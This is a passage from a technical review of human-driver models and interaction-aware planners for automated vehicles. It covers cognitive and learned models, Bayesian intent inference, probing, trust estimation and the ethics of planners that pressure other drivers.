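Accumulation also helps to explain when people brake. The image of a car ahead expands on the driver's retina as the gap closes, an effect known as looming. In several comparisons, accumulated looming predicted brake timing better than a fixed looming threshold, but in one of them an ordinary statistical regression fitted the data better than either. A related model accumulates surprise, a measure of how far events depart from what the driver predicted.

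Most of the publications that estimated a model's parameters pooled data from all their participants, so their models describe an average driver who may not resemble any real one. Most also evaluated the model only on the data used to fit it. The reviewers disclose that 23 of the 28 publications share at least one author with the review. The field is small, and few independent groups have tried to find where its models fail.

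Most of these models also treat the approaching vehicle as if its driver did not respond to the pedestrian. In *Explaining human interactions on the road*, Markkula, Lin and colleagues (2023) built a larger model in which a driver and a pedestrian each reason about the other, and tested which psychological assumptions it needed to reproduce five known behaviours. These include short-stopping, in which a driver brakes harder than necessary to encourage a pedestrian to cross, and speeding up to claim priority.

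A basic version, in which each person valued only the next half second, reproduced two of the five behaviours: pedestrians slow down before crossing in front of a yielding car, and then start to cross before it has stopped. Adding estimates of the other person's intentions didn't produce short-stopping, which appeared only when the simulated driver also looked further ahead and considered how the pedestrian would respond to the car's braking. The driver then brakes harder because this makes the pedestrian more likely to cross promptly, which lets the driver move again sooner.

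The remaining behaviour, hesitation before a gap, came from noise in perception. A pedestrian who thinks the car is nearer than it is loses a few seconds, but one who thinks it is farther away may be hit. Pedestrians therefore tend to slow down even when they are equally likely to misjudge the distance in either direction. Markkula and colleagues narrowed down the model with 7,200 simulator trials from 60 participants and successfully predicted outcomes in a second data set. The model covers a driver meeting a pedestrian, so the details may not apply to two cars, although similar behaviours do occur between drivers.

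*A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) describes a simulation of two drivers at a merge. Each driver has a plan, which the car's movement reveals, and a belief about where the other will go. Drivers change their plan only when the risk of a collision exceeds a personal threshold. The model reproduced who merged first, the gap between the cars and the way people hold a steady acceleration for a while and then change it abruptly. It also reproduced misunderstandings in which both drivers start by doing the same thing. But the experiment behind it had only two cars, which could speed up or slow down but not steer.

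### Learning from recorded traffic

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to learn a driver model from data. Researchers train a neural network on thousands of recorded situations, each paired with the action the human driver took, until its outputs are close to those actions. They don't have to choose the features by hand, so the network can learn patterns they hadn't thought of. Trajectory predictors work in much the same way, but output a path several seconds long.

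Developers usually score these predictions by displacement error, the distance between a car's predicted and actual positions. The average displacement error is the mean over the whole predicted path, and the final displacement error is the distance at its end. Suppose a model predicts that a car will continue at constant speed, but the driver brakes gently at one metre per second squared. After one, two, three, four and five seconds, the predicted position is 0.5, 2, 4.5, 8 and 12.5 metres too far forward. The average error over these five points is 5.5 metres, and the final error is 12.5 metres.

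If the driver instead keeps the predicted speed but moves over one lane, in front of the automated vehicle, the final error is only 3.5 metres, the width of the lane. Yet this is the mistake that could cause a crash. Siebinga and colleagues similarly note that a predicted path that collides with a car in the next lane may differ from the real one by only a small sideways distance.

In *Beyond RMSE*, Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2022) examined what displacement scores miss. RMSE, the root mean square error, is a displacement score that penalises large errors more heavily. The researchers trained three models on recordings from two American motorways to predict five seconds of a car's movement from the previous three. At five seconds the errors were 4.5, 5.6 and 6.2 metres, an apparently clear ranking.

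All three predictors did equally well at predicting which car would reach a merging point first. In the recordings, this was whichever car had a clear lead. They did worse on courtesy lane changes, when a motorway driver moves over to let someone in. On the less congested motorway, human drivers changed lane more often five seconds before a merge if the two cars were due to arrive within a second of each other. None of the predictors reproduced this difference, and the one with the lowest displacement error predicted the fewest lane changes.

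The evidence for the courtesy effect is weak. The effect was statistically significant in only one of ten comparisons (five time windows on each of two motorways), which could easily be chance. The finding that the best-scoring predictor missed most lane changes is better supported, since it held on both motorways.

A second difficulty is that a learned model may score well in open-loop tests but behave strangely as a simulated driver. In open-loop use, the model produces one fixed path from what it has observed so far. In closed-loop use, it produces a new action at every step, so each small mistake changes the situation it responds to next. The simulated car can then drift into positions that no driver in the recordings ever got into.

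In *General-purpose LLMs as Models of Human Driver Behavior*, Mohammad, Mooi and Zgonnikov (2026) ran closed-loop tests of two language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, that had not been trained on driving data for the purpose. They used the same kind of two-car merge that Siebinga and colleagues had used with people, with two copies of the same model driving the two cars. Once a second, the software described the cars' positions and speeds in text, and the language model replied with a plan for the next four seconds. The simulator carried out the first second of each plan. Each model completed 110 merges, which the study compared with 962 human merges.

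| | Human drivers | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges that ended in a collision | 2.83% | 0% | 25.45% |
| Average gap at the merge | 3.85 m | 9.28 m | 3.84 m |
| Merges in which both drivers clearly changed speed | 53.0% | 94.5% | 42.7% |
| Effect of a larger projected lead on going first | More likely | More likely | More likely |
| Effect of a higher relative speed on going first | Less likely | No clear effect | More likely |

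The last row shows that people were less likely to go first in the faster car when the projected lead at the merge was the same. A faster car with the same projected lead starts further back, and drivers seem to give weight to where the cars are now. Neither language model reproduced this effect with the standard prompt.

Gemini's average gap was within a centimetre of the human average, yet it crashed about nine times as often. The results also depended on the prompt. When Mohammad and colleagues stopped showing o3 its own previous plan, its response to relative speed became human-like, but the same change made Gemini's behaviour less human-like overall. Removing the instruction to drive like a human reduced Gemini's collision rate to 14.55%. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to check each new model and prompt.

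Some driver models are functions simple enough to read, the opposite extreme from language models. In *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression*, DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues (2025) had 85 pairs of drivers, in Israel and New York, meet at an unsigned junction in a simulator. They modelled each driver's acceleration and turning as a weighted sum of the distance to the other car and the driver's own departure from an ideal path. The weights show which of the two matters more. DiPirro and colleagues accept that a linear rule probably gets the size of some responses wrong, since a car 50 metres away matters much less than one five metres away.

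*Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to people meeting automated vehicles. Fifty drivers in a virtual-reality simulator approached a four-way junction at the same time as an automated car. One version of the car always yielded, another never did, and a third adapted to the driver, using a network trained on encounters between people. A response map is a function that takes the recent movements of both cars and returns the human driver's acceleration or braking. The researchers fitted a separate linear map for each situation and type of car, using the preceding three seconds of movement and a half-second delay for reaction time.

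Most of the maps looked sensible, with drivers braking as the automated car crossed in front of them and accelerating once it had gone. The maps also differed between types of automated car. In one situation, drivers braked when the yielding or adaptive car went first, but accelerated behind the car that never yielded because it cleared the junction so quickly.

The published fit is a weak test of the maps. The average squared error on held-out trials was below 1 for all 31 maps, out of a possible 4. But acceleration is scaled from −1 to 1, so a model that always predicted zero would never have an error above 1. Some maps were also based on fewer than ten trials. The differences between car types are plausible, but confirming them would take a larger experiment.

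### Working out what one driver intends

Bayes' rule gives the size of the correction that the software should make to its general expectations as it watches one particular driver.

Say the software gives the driver an even chance of yielding, a prior probability of 0.5. Its driver model predicts that a driver who means to yield will brake during the next second with probability 0.7, and one who means to go first with probability 0.2. The car brakes. The new probability that the driver is yielding is

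(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.45 = 0.78

If the software detects braking again in the next second, 0.78 becomes the new prior and the same calculation gives 0.92. If the car had not braked in the first second, the probability would have dropped from 0.5 to 0.27.

The estimate is only as accurate as the probabilities in the driver model. If yielding drivers really brake with probability 0.4 and others with probability 0.3, seeing a driver brake once should raise the estimated probability of yielding from 0.5 to only 0.57. The probability for non-yielding drivers should never be close to zero, because drivers also brake for other reasons.

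The second update also treats the two sightings as independent evidence. A tracker refreshes its data about ten times a second, but ten readings of a single brake press are not independent. If the software counted them all, the odds that the driver was yielding would grow 3.5-fold with each reading, and the estimated probability would be close to 1 within a second. A cautious developer would count each press once and let the estimate decay over time, since people change their minds.

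One of the three predictors that Srinivasan and colleagues tested works this way. It lists the goals that the map allows, such as staying in the lane, changing lane or leaving the motorway, and generates a path towards each. It then compares the paths with what the car has done so far and updates the probability of each goal. The calculation is easy to inspect, and its parameters have physical meanings. However, this version ignores neighbouring vehicles, and it had the largest displacement error of the three at five seconds.

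### Selfish and generous drivers

The same kind of inference can estimate a driver's character as well as their immediate intention. Social value orientation is a psychologist's measure of how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome compared with their own. Researchers usually express it as an angle:

value = cos(angle) × own reward + sin(angle) × other person's reward

At 0 degrees a person cares only about themselves, at 45 degrees they weigh both people equally, and at 90 degrees they care only about the other person. People with negative angles would accept some loss to make the other person lose. Suppose a driver loses 2 units by letting another car in, the other driver gains 3, and refusing changes nothing. The driver should let the car in if 3 × sin(angle) is greater than 2 × cos(angle), which is true above about 34 degrees.

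In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, Schwarting and colleagues (2019) built this into a driver model for motorway merging and for left turns across oncoming traffic. They treated each encounter as a game in which each driver makes the best response to the others. Their software estimates each driver's orientation from how they drive and uses it to predict their path. Including the orientation reduced prediction error by 25%. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, they validated this result on 92 human merges.

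That is a useful gain, but 92 merges is a small sample, and the measure was again an average error. Siebinga and colleagues regard such averages as only rudimentary evidence of how well a model captures what drivers do. For instance, a lower average would not show whether the model got better at predicting who yields or only how fast they drive.

It is also unclear how much a driver's character matters. In the merging experiment reported by Siebinga, who went first depended mostly on the cars' starting speeds and positions, not on differences between the drivers. Yet his analysis of German motorway recordings found that in similar situations some drivers slow down and others change lane. Both findings can hold if starting speeds and positions usually settle who goes first, while style affects how it happens and decides the close cases. Style would then matter a good deal in the merge from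 the start of this report, where the cars are level and moving at the same speed.

An estimate of orientation can also be wrong if the software mistakes a driver's circumstances for character. A driver who refuses to let a car in may be selfish, or may be afraid to brake because a lorry is close behind. The software would need to include the lorry in the driver's own reward before drawing any conclusion about the driver's character.

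### When the automated vehicle acts differently

A driver model with low error on recorded traffic may still fail to predict how people would respond to a manoeuvre that an interaction-aware controller has not yet made. Recordings contain only what happened, and each driver in them was responding to other people who had their own reasons for acting.

In 100 recorded merges, half the merging drivers might drop back and half go ahead, whatever the motorway driver does. The motorway drivers see what the merging driver is doing and react, speeding up in 40 of the 50 cases where the merging driver drops back and in only 2 of the other 50. A network trained on these recordings could learn that merging drivers drop back when the motorway car speeds up and otherwise go ahead, a rule that is right in 88 of the 100 cases. On that basis, an automated vehicle would expect the merging driver to give way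 about 95% of the time if it sped up. Only half would, because the motorway drivers in the recordings sped up in response to merging drivers dropping back and did not cause them to do so.

Real drivers respond to one another, so a real data set would contain some of both effects, and prediction error can't separate them. Srinivasan and colleagues tested one predictor that ignored neighbouring cars and two that took them into account. All three matched the human pattern of who merges first almost perfectly, although the one that ignored neighbours would give the same forecast whether the automated vehicle braked or accelerated.

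Rahmani and colleagues call this problem counterfactual validity under intervention, and list it among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation had not fully addressed. It is likely to be worst for automated vehicles that drive unlike anything in the recordings, for example by leaving longer gaps than people do or stopping more readily. In principle, cognitive models have some advantage here. If a driver decides by accumulating evidence about time and distance, the same process should apply to a gap that an automated car leaves. But this holds only if the model describes the process correctly, and few researchers have tested their models on new situations.

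Markkula (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, argues that modellers should concentrate on the aspects of human behaviour that most affect whether an interaction succeeds. By that standard, a five-metre error in predicting the position of a car leaving the motorway may not matter, while a half-second error in predicting when a merging driver commits to going first could lead to a collision.

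The direct way to test whether a model gets such responses right is to let people meet automated vehicles that behave in several ways, fit the model to some of those encounters and check whether it predicts the rest. Broaddus and colleagues collected roughly the right kind of data, with cars that yield, refuse to yield or adapt. But they fitted a separate response map for each type of car, so their study doesn't show whether a map learned from the yielding car would have predicted what drivers did when the car refused.

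## Adapting to the other driver

A driver model gives the planner a probability, but the planner still has to choose a manoeuvre. Suppose the two cars in the merge change places, so the automated vehicle is on the slip road and the human driver is level with it on the motorway. The automated vehicle can move over in front of the human driver or drop back and join behind. Say the planner gives dropping back a penalty of 10 for delay and discomfort. Moving over has no penalty if the human driver makes room and a penalty of 100 if they don't.

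If *p* is the probability that the driver yields, moving over has an expected cost of 100 × (1 − *p*). After the software detects the driver braking once, Bayes' rule gives *p* = 0.78, as before. The expected cost is then 22, so the vehicle waits. After the software detects braking a second time, *p* rises to 0.92 and the expected cost falls to about 8, so the vehicle merges.

The switch comes at *p* = 0.9 if failure carries a penalty of 100, which might suit an aborted merge with some hard braking. If failure means a collision with a penalty of 10,000, *p* has to exceed 0.999. Starting from *p* = 0.5, the car would have to see the other driver braking six times, at one observation a second. That would use six of the nine seconds that the slip road allows, and by then the gap would be obvious anyway.

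The vehicle's own moves also affect *p*, but this calculation treats *p* as a fact about the other driver that the vehicle can only observe.

### When no move looks safe

A planner that ignores this influence treats the other cars as moving obstacles and looks for a route that avoids every path it has forecast for them. This works well when there is plenty of room, but in dense traffic the planner may find no route.

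In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the freezing robot problem. Once a scene becomes complex enough, the planner rates every way forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists.

Growing uncertainty is the easiest cause to see. Suppose the software's estimate of each car's speed has a typical error of one metre a second. Five seconds ahead, that alone gives a typical position error of five metres, so the planner has to allow ten metres either way for about 95% confidence. If the cars on the motorway are 4.5 metres long and follow one another at 30-metre intervals, centre to centre, the stretches of road they might occupy are only 5.5 metres apart, even though a human driver would merge into that traffic without much thought.

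Many researchers therefore tried to sharpen the predictions, but Trautman and Krause argued that uncertainty has little to do with the problem. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) considered a planner that knows everyone's future path exactly. Each additional person leaves less floor free, so in a dense enough crowd no path remains. Even a few people walking towards the robot shoulder to shoulder can make it take the long way round, although they would have parted to let it through. In one cafeteria run, a robot that expected no cooperation hit a wall while trying to keep out of people's way.

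The "perfect" forecasts in this argument are perfect only if nobody reacts to the robot. Suppose a car on a motorway slip road needs to merge into a slow queue with ten metres between cars. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of what the queuing drivers would do without the merging car shows no gap big enough to merge into, but one of them will often make room when the merging car indicates.

Trautman's remedy was to predict the robot and the people together. His model starts with a separate probability distribution over each one's path, and multiplies in a factor for every pair at every moment:

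1 − α × exp(−*d*² / 2*h*²)

Here *d* is the distance between the two, *h* sets how much room they keep, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much closeness lowers the factor. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 when the two are in the same place, 0.40 at a distance of *h* and 0.99 at three times *h*. Futures in which anyone comes too close become improbable, and in many of the more probable ones everyone moves aside a little. The robot then follows its own part of the most probable joint future.

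He tested this over 488 runs in a busy university dining hall. A planner that assumed no cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often as the best cooperative version. That version did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control, in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. The robot was slow and the people were on foot, so a misjudged gap was far less dangerous than it would be at 80 km/h.

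Trautman also considered the simpler fix of assuming that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot picks. He rejected it because the robot would act as though it controlled the crowd, which would make it obnoxious and potentially dangerous.

### Planning on the other driver's reply

The best-known interaction-aware controller for cars comes close to that rejected fix. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, started from the observation that a car's actions affect other drivers whether or not its software allows for this. Their controller solves one optimisation inside another:

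*h*\*(*a*) = the *h* that maximises *R*ₕ(*a*, *h*)

*a*\* = the *a* that maximises *R*ᵥ(*a*, *h*\*(*a*))

The first line gives the human driver's best reply *h*\* to a candidate manoeuvre *a*, under a reward function *R*ₕ that the researchers learned from human driving by inverse reinforcement learning. The second line gives the manoeuvre with the highest reward *R*ᵥ for the vehicle, assuming the driver replies that way. The software carries out the beginning of the plan, then solves the problem again from the new positions.

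Some invented numbers for the merge show what difference this makes.

| Automated vehicle | Human driver | Human driver's reward | Automated vehicle's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves over in front | Keeps speed | −20 | 100 |
| Moves over in front | Eases off | −2 | 0 |
| Drops back | Keeps speed | 0 | 10 |
| Drops back | Eases off | −2 | 10 |

A planner that predicts a steady speed for the human driver compares a penalty of 100 for moving over with 10 for dropping back, so it drops back. The nested planner predicts that the driver will ease off when a car moves over, because the driver prefers −2 for easing off to −20 for holding speed. Its penalty for moving over is therefore 0, against 10 for dropping back, so it moves over.

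Each driver's best move depends on the other's, so there is no obvious place to start the calculation. Sadigh's overview, *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, describes a simplification called a Stackelberg game, in which the vehicle is always the leader and the human driver is the follower, who responds to its move. This assumes that the driver sees and understands the vehicle's move, which a driver looking at a phone does not.

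The optimisation produced several behaviours that nobody had programmed. The simulated car merged in front of a human driver to slow them down, straddled two lanes to push a driver into a third, and backed up slightly at a junction to get the other driver to go first. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) reported that a car planning this way was more efficient than one that treated the person as a moving obstacle.

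The evidence from people is limited. In the original user study, as Scarì and colleagues describe it, eight participants drove in a simulator with a top-down view and encountered the controller while changing lanes and at junctions, sometimes attentive and sometimes distracted. Sadigh and colleagues concluded that the car could bring about the intended changes. But they mostly inspected averaged paths by eye, and their only systematic results were for coarse outcomes such as whether the person yielded. Almost anyone will brake for a car that cuts in, so yielding is weak evidence that the model of the driver is right. It also doesn't show whether the participants thought the car had behaved reasonably.

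Siebinga and colleagues later tested this kind of reward model on German motorway recordings and found serious faults, and a group in Delft has since tried the controller on drivers at a merge. Rival controllers have not been tested much more thoroughly. The most thorough study that Scarì and colleagues found had 24 participants, each of whom encountered the controller only three times.

### Edging forward to find out

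The nested planner in the table behaves as if the driver were certain to yield. A planner that represents uncertainty about the driver can reduce it by probing, which means making a small, reversible move mainly to see how the driver responds.

Consider again the moment when the probability of yielding is 0.78. Merging has an expected cost of 22 and dropping back costs 10. A third choice is to watch for another second and then decide. With the driver model used earlier, in which yielding drivers brake with probability 0.7 and others with probability 0.2, the software will see braking 59% of the time and merge at an expected cost of about 7.5. Otherwise it will drop back:

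0.59 × 7.5 + 0.41 × 10 ≈ 8.5

Now suppose the vehicle edges towards the lane line during that second. A driver who means to yield will probably brake promptly, and one who doesn't will probably close the gap, so let the two probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1. The software will then see braking 72% of the time, and the remaining risk after seeing it is much smaller:

0.72 × 3 + 0.28 × 10 ≈ 5.0

Probing is therefore worthwhile if the delay, discomfort and alarm from the nudge total less than about 3.5. All of the benefit comes from cases in which the driver's response changes what the vehicle does. If the vehicle would drop back whatever the driver did, the nudge would only annoy people.

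In the 2018 paper, Sadigh's group had cars inch forward at a junction to see whether they could go, and found that this revealed the other driver's style or attention much better than passive watching did. Two planners from 2026 develop the idea in different ways.

The planning software in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) samples many random variations on its current plan. For each group of similar variations, a network trained on recorded traffic predicts, step by step, several possible responses from the surrounding cars and the probability of each. The software scores every plan on speed, route-keeping and collision risk, then averages the plans, with weights that fall exponentially as the score worsens. It carries out the first action of the averaged plan and repeats the process.

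The planner probes the other driver even though its scoring has no explicit reward for gaining information. When a plan leaves the other driver's response unclear, that driver's predicted positions cover more of the road, which raises the plan's estimated collision risk. A plan that would draw a clear response therefore scores better.

The researchers compared this planner with four simpler ones built from the same components. They ran 20 simulations of each scenario, with surrounding drivers ranging from cooperative to uncooperative.

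| How the planner forecasts other cars | Collisions when merging from a slip road | Average time to merge | Deadlocks when turning left across traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently of its own plan | 10% | 11.5 s | 15% |
| In response to its previous plan only | 25% | 7.8 s | 10% |
| One most likely response to each new plan | 20% | 7.5 s | 20% |
| Several responses to each new plan, with fixed probabilities | 15% | 9.1 s | 30% |
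| Several responses, with probabilities that change along the path | 0% | 8.3 s | 5% |

The three planners in the middle rows expected other cars to respond but did not probe, and they collided more often at the slip road than the planner that treated other cars as obstacles. Mustafa and colleagues attribute these collisions to overoptimistic predictions that the approaching car would yield, roughly the problem Trautman had warned about. The obstacle planner was the slowest to merge and still collided in two of 20 runs.

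The samples are small, and no collisions in 20 runs is compatible with a true collision rate as high as 14%. Some of the success rates reported for a separate lane-change scenario, such as 37.5%, are impossible with 20 runs but possible with 16. The simulated drivers followed a variant of the Intelligent Driver Model, so the tests do not show how real people would react to being probed.

Chakravarty, Dolan and Lyu (2026), in *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving*, describe a planner that explicitly rewards actions expected to reduce its uncertainty about the other driver and also nudge the encounter towards a safe pattern. It assigns probabilities to whether the driver is aggressive, neutral or cooperative, and to the ways each kind of driver might move. It measures uncertainty by entropy, which for two options is 1 bit when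 they are equally likely, 0.76 bits when one has a probability of 0.78, and 0.40 bits when that probability is 0.92.

A limit on tail risk constrains the probing. The software simulates 100 futures and averages the penalties of the worst five. If 95 futures have a penalty of 2 and five have a penalty of 100, the average of the worst five is 100, but the overall average is only 6.9, less than the 10 for dropping back in the merge example. A planner that used only the overall average would go ahead, while a strict enough limit on the worst-five average would stop it.

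In 500 simulated merges, the planner succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 82% to 92% for three earlier methods, and took about two seconds where the others took roughly five to seven. It also left smaller gaps, which Chakravarty and colleagues present as deliberate efficiency. However, the simulated human drivers were deterministic and reacted predictably to probes, which is close to the best case for a planner that relies on probing. Even so, it sometimes crashed or failed to finish the manoeuvre in dense, very fast traffic, where it had little room for a useful probe and where knowing the other driver's intention matters most.

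### Learning to adapt by imitation and self-play

The planners above search for a manoeuvre at every step, but developers can instead train a network to produce one directly. One way is imitation learning, which here means using behaviour cloning to drive the automated vehicle rather than to predict other people. The network can learn to adapt without an explicit model of the other driver. If the people in the recordings usually eased off for a car slightly ahead on the slip road, the network will tend to do the same.

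The network also picks up people's bad habits, and it has few examples of situations that careful drivers rarely get into, such as a merge that has already gone wrong. Self-play provides experience of these situations. Copies of one network drive all the cars in a simulator, and reinforcement learning strengthens behavior that led to progress and weakens behavior that led to collisions. The copies drive badly at first, so they have many near-collisions and learn how to get out of them. Yielding and edging forward can emerge because each copy does better when it adjusts to the others.

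In self-play, a driving policy trains with copies of itself, so it can learn conventions that human drivers don't share. Suppose the copies learn that when two cars are level, the car on the slip road always goes first. Their merges run smoothly because every copy follows the rule, but human drivers on the motorway haven't learned it, and many will expect the opposite. A nearly perfect record in self-play is therefore weak evidence of how the policy will perform in mixed traffic.

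Developers can give the simulated drivers different rewards, making some impatient and others timid, so that the network doesn't rely on a single convention. They can also penalise the network for departing too far from recorded human driving. Either measure should narrow the gap between simulated and real driving, but developers still need to test the finished car with people to learn how they respond to it.

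### Estimating the other driver's trust

Two projects from 2025 adjust the automated vehicle's behavior to how much the other driver trusts it, meaning how willing that driver is to rely on it to behave as expected. Trust is harder to observe than braking, and the two projects handle it very differently.

*TGLD* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a merging planner that treats the encounter as a game and weights the human driver's interests in proportion to the driver's estimated trust. It also rewards the vehicle for behaviour that should seem trustworthy. One part of this reward is higher when the driver behind is likely to respond favourably, and the other is higher when the vehicle's most probable action is clearly more probable than the second, which makes the vehicle easier to read.

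To estimate trust, the software samples many possible paths for the human driver and labels each as going forward, falling back or uncertain. Trust is the share of paths that are not uncertain. If 60 of 100 sampled paths go forward, 25 fall back and 15 are uncertain, trust is 0.85. This score measures how predictable the driver is, so a driver who is plainly refusing to let the vehicle in would score as highly as one who is plainly making room. A driver who always speeds past the car because they distrust it could therefore get a high trust score.

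This planner was tested with 36 human drivers in a surround-screen simulator at Tsinghua University. A questionnaire classed half of them as aggressive and half as defensive. The automated vehicle signalled and tried to merge, and the drivers decided whether to yield. Based on questionnaires afterwards, 21 encounters were classed as high-trust and 15 as low-trust. Among defensive drivers, the low-trust encounters were more erratic, with the smallest time gap falling to 0.84 seconds.

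Pan and colleagues also compared the planner with a version that lacked the trust mechanism. With the mechanism, average speed was higher (13 to 15 metres a second, against 11 to 13) and the ride was smoother, and the smallest time gap did not differ significantly. They say they ran both versions in identical merging simulations, but do not make clear whether people drove in them. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the trust estimate from that of the two extra rewards, so the gain may come from the vehicle being easier to read.

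*Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) models two cars that reach a junction together. The human driver starts with a 20% belief that the automated vehicle plans to go, and will wait for a clear road only if that belief reaches 40%, the point at which the risk of a crash outweighs the delay. The automated vehicle can try to raise the belief by nudging forward. The study was done only in simulation, with a trust value that was fixed and known to the vehicle.

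Trust determines how far the nudge moves the driver's belief:

new belief = (1 − trust) × old belief + trust × Bayesian belief

At a trust of 0.6, the Bayesian belief has to reach about 53% for the new belief to reach 40%. Below a trust of 0.25, no nudge can raise the new belief to 40%, and the vehicle should yield. The planner always nudges when it plans to go, and it nudges about 22% of the time when it plans to stop, which is the highest rate at which the nudge is still persuasive. It therefore nudges in about 37.5% of encounters, and in those encounters the simulated driver waits for a clear road.

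In an hour of simulated traffic, this method produced no collisions. A version that assumed full trust nudged too weakly (1.45 units of distance where 1.64 were needed), assumed the driver had agreed, and collided in 20.3% of encounters. A version that never nudged also had no collisions, but its vehicles always yielded and traffic backed up behind them.

### Pushing people around, and being pushed

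A planner that predicts people will give way can end up routinely forcing them to. It is odd for a car to block two lanes to move a stranger into a third. Part of Sadigh's reply is that a car affects other people on the road even if it ignores that effect. The overview of her work adds that the behaviour such a planner produces is more efficient and "in many settings safer". People also influence each other on the road, for instance by braking early to encourage a pedestrian to cross.

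That answers the complaint that the car exerts influence at all, but not a complaint about whose interests count. In the nested optimisation, the human driver's reward is used only to predict what they will do. Suppose a lorry is close behind the human driver in the merge, so they would lose 15 by easing off instead of 2. They would still rather lose 15 than 20, so the planner still predicts that they will ease off, and it moves over with no loss to itself. If the planner added their loss to its own, it would compare 15 with the 10 it loses by dropping back, and it would drop back. With the original loss of 2, it would still go ahead. Weighing the other driver's outcome in this way, much as social value orientation does, prevents the most harmful merges without making the vehicle overly cautious, provided the software takes the lorry into account.

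Peng and colleagues offer their method of persuading drivers as a transparent alternative to manipulation, because the vehicle publicly commits to its nudging policy beforehand. But by their figures, nearly half of the nudges (17.5 of every 37.5) come from a car that intends to stop. The drivers in the model know this and still find it worth waiting, but real drivers will not have read the policy, so to them such a nudge is a bluff. Peng and colleagues chose the length of the nudge so that a driver's intuition should lead to the same belief as the published policy. However, they assumed what that intuition is and have not yet tested it on anyone.

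Conversely, people may exploit a car that always gives way. In the version without nudges, the simulated drivers never waited because they had no reason to. An occasional long wait matters little, but at a busy junction the car may never get to move. Assertive planners are meant to prevent this, but Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which such strategies lost their influence over repeated encounters, which can leave people driving more recklessly than before. Adding randomness to the car's behaviour prolongs the influence, but only by making the car harder to predict.

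A wrong driver model makes both problems worse, though not equally. If the software estimates a 0.92 chance that the other driver will yield when the true chance is 0.7, it merges expecting a penalty of 8 but incurs 30 on average, 20 more than if it had waited. If it estimates 0.7 when the true chance is 0.95, it waits and incurs a penalty of 10, when merging would have averaged 5. The first mistake adds four times as large a penalty as the second, which is a good reason to lean towards caution in any single encounter. Over thousands of encounters, though, other drivers learn from the cautious mistake that they can push in.

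Developers have several partial defences against drivers who don't cooperate. In Trautman's model, evidence that someone is not cooperating eventually outweighs the expectation that they will, and the robot goes round them. Chakravarty and colleagues cap the worst-case cost, and Peng and colleagues have the vehicle yield when persuasion looks hopeless. But the cap covers the worst five of 100 futures simulated with a driver model, so it offers no protection against a driver who refuses to yield if the model never produces one. A check that uses only measured distances and speeds, such as automatic emergency braking, avoids this weakness, but it acts late, and the sudden braking may surprise the driver behind.

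## What other drivers may expect of an automated vehicle

A human driver predicts what an automated vehicle will do while the vehicle's planner is predicting the driver's behavior. Whether the driver's prediction comes true depends on what the driver expects and where that expectation came from.

### Two meanings of "expected"

Suppose a town road has a speed limit of 50 km/h and nearly everyone drives at 60. A driver coming up behind an automated vehicle predicts that it will do 60, but a driver waiting to pull out of a side road is entitled to expect no more than 50, because that is the limit. If the vehicle keeps to 50, it surprises the driver behind. If it does 60, it covers the last 60 metres to the side road in 3.6 seconds instead of 4.3, so the driver pulling out has 0.7 seconds less than they had a right to.

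Fraade-Blanar, Favarò and colleagues (2025), in *Being good (at driving)*, distinguish empirical from normative expectations, terms they take from the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri. An empirical expectation is a belief, usually based on experience, that people will behave in a certain way. A normative expectation is a belief that they ought to behave that way. For example, Americans can expect some of the drivers around them to be drunk, though hardly anyone thinks people should drive drunk. The two sometimes nearly coincide, as with car seats, which 98.8% of American children under one were using in 2021.

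There may also be no settled norm. In one American survey, 19% of people thought hands-free phone calls while driving were dangerous, and 42% supported a ban.

For awareness violations, the expected response is what a driver may reasonably count on, which is closer to a normative expectation (what the vehicle should do) than an empirical one (what the driver predicts it will do). But a driver's surprise depends on the empirical expectation, so a vehicle can do what it should and still startle the driver behind it.

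### Traffic law

Law is the most public source of expectations, since even a visitor from another country can look it up. California requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles comply with the state's vehicle code and local rules, except where a departure makes the occupants or other road users safer. A Chinese paper to a UN working party made a more detailed proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a website that tracks vehicle regulation. It proposed that automated vehicles follow the same traffic rules as human drivers, and described how to check compliance using 12 core driving tasks and 398 criteria, in simulation, on closed test sites and on real roads.

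However, much of what happens between two drivers falls outside the rules. The driver on a slip road usually has to give way, but the law rarely specifies how much the motorway driver should slow down to help, or what gap is too small.

Rules can also conflict. American drivers may not cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, so a driver stuck behind a stopped delivery truck has to break one rule or the other. Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo, gave this example in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025). Most people would drive round the truck, and Waymo's cars now do so too.

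### Local convention

Where the law leaves room, drivers rely on custom, such as moving over to let someone merge. In *Developing Robot Driver Etiquette Based on Naturalistic Human Driving Behavior*, Huang, Zhang and Peng (2018) criticized designers for considering safety and efficiency but ignoring the "driving culture" around the vehicle. As a first step, they extracted typical human driving behaviour from a large set of recordings. Custom also varies by region. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues point out that a lane change that people in one region resent as cutting in may be normal, even necessary, in another.

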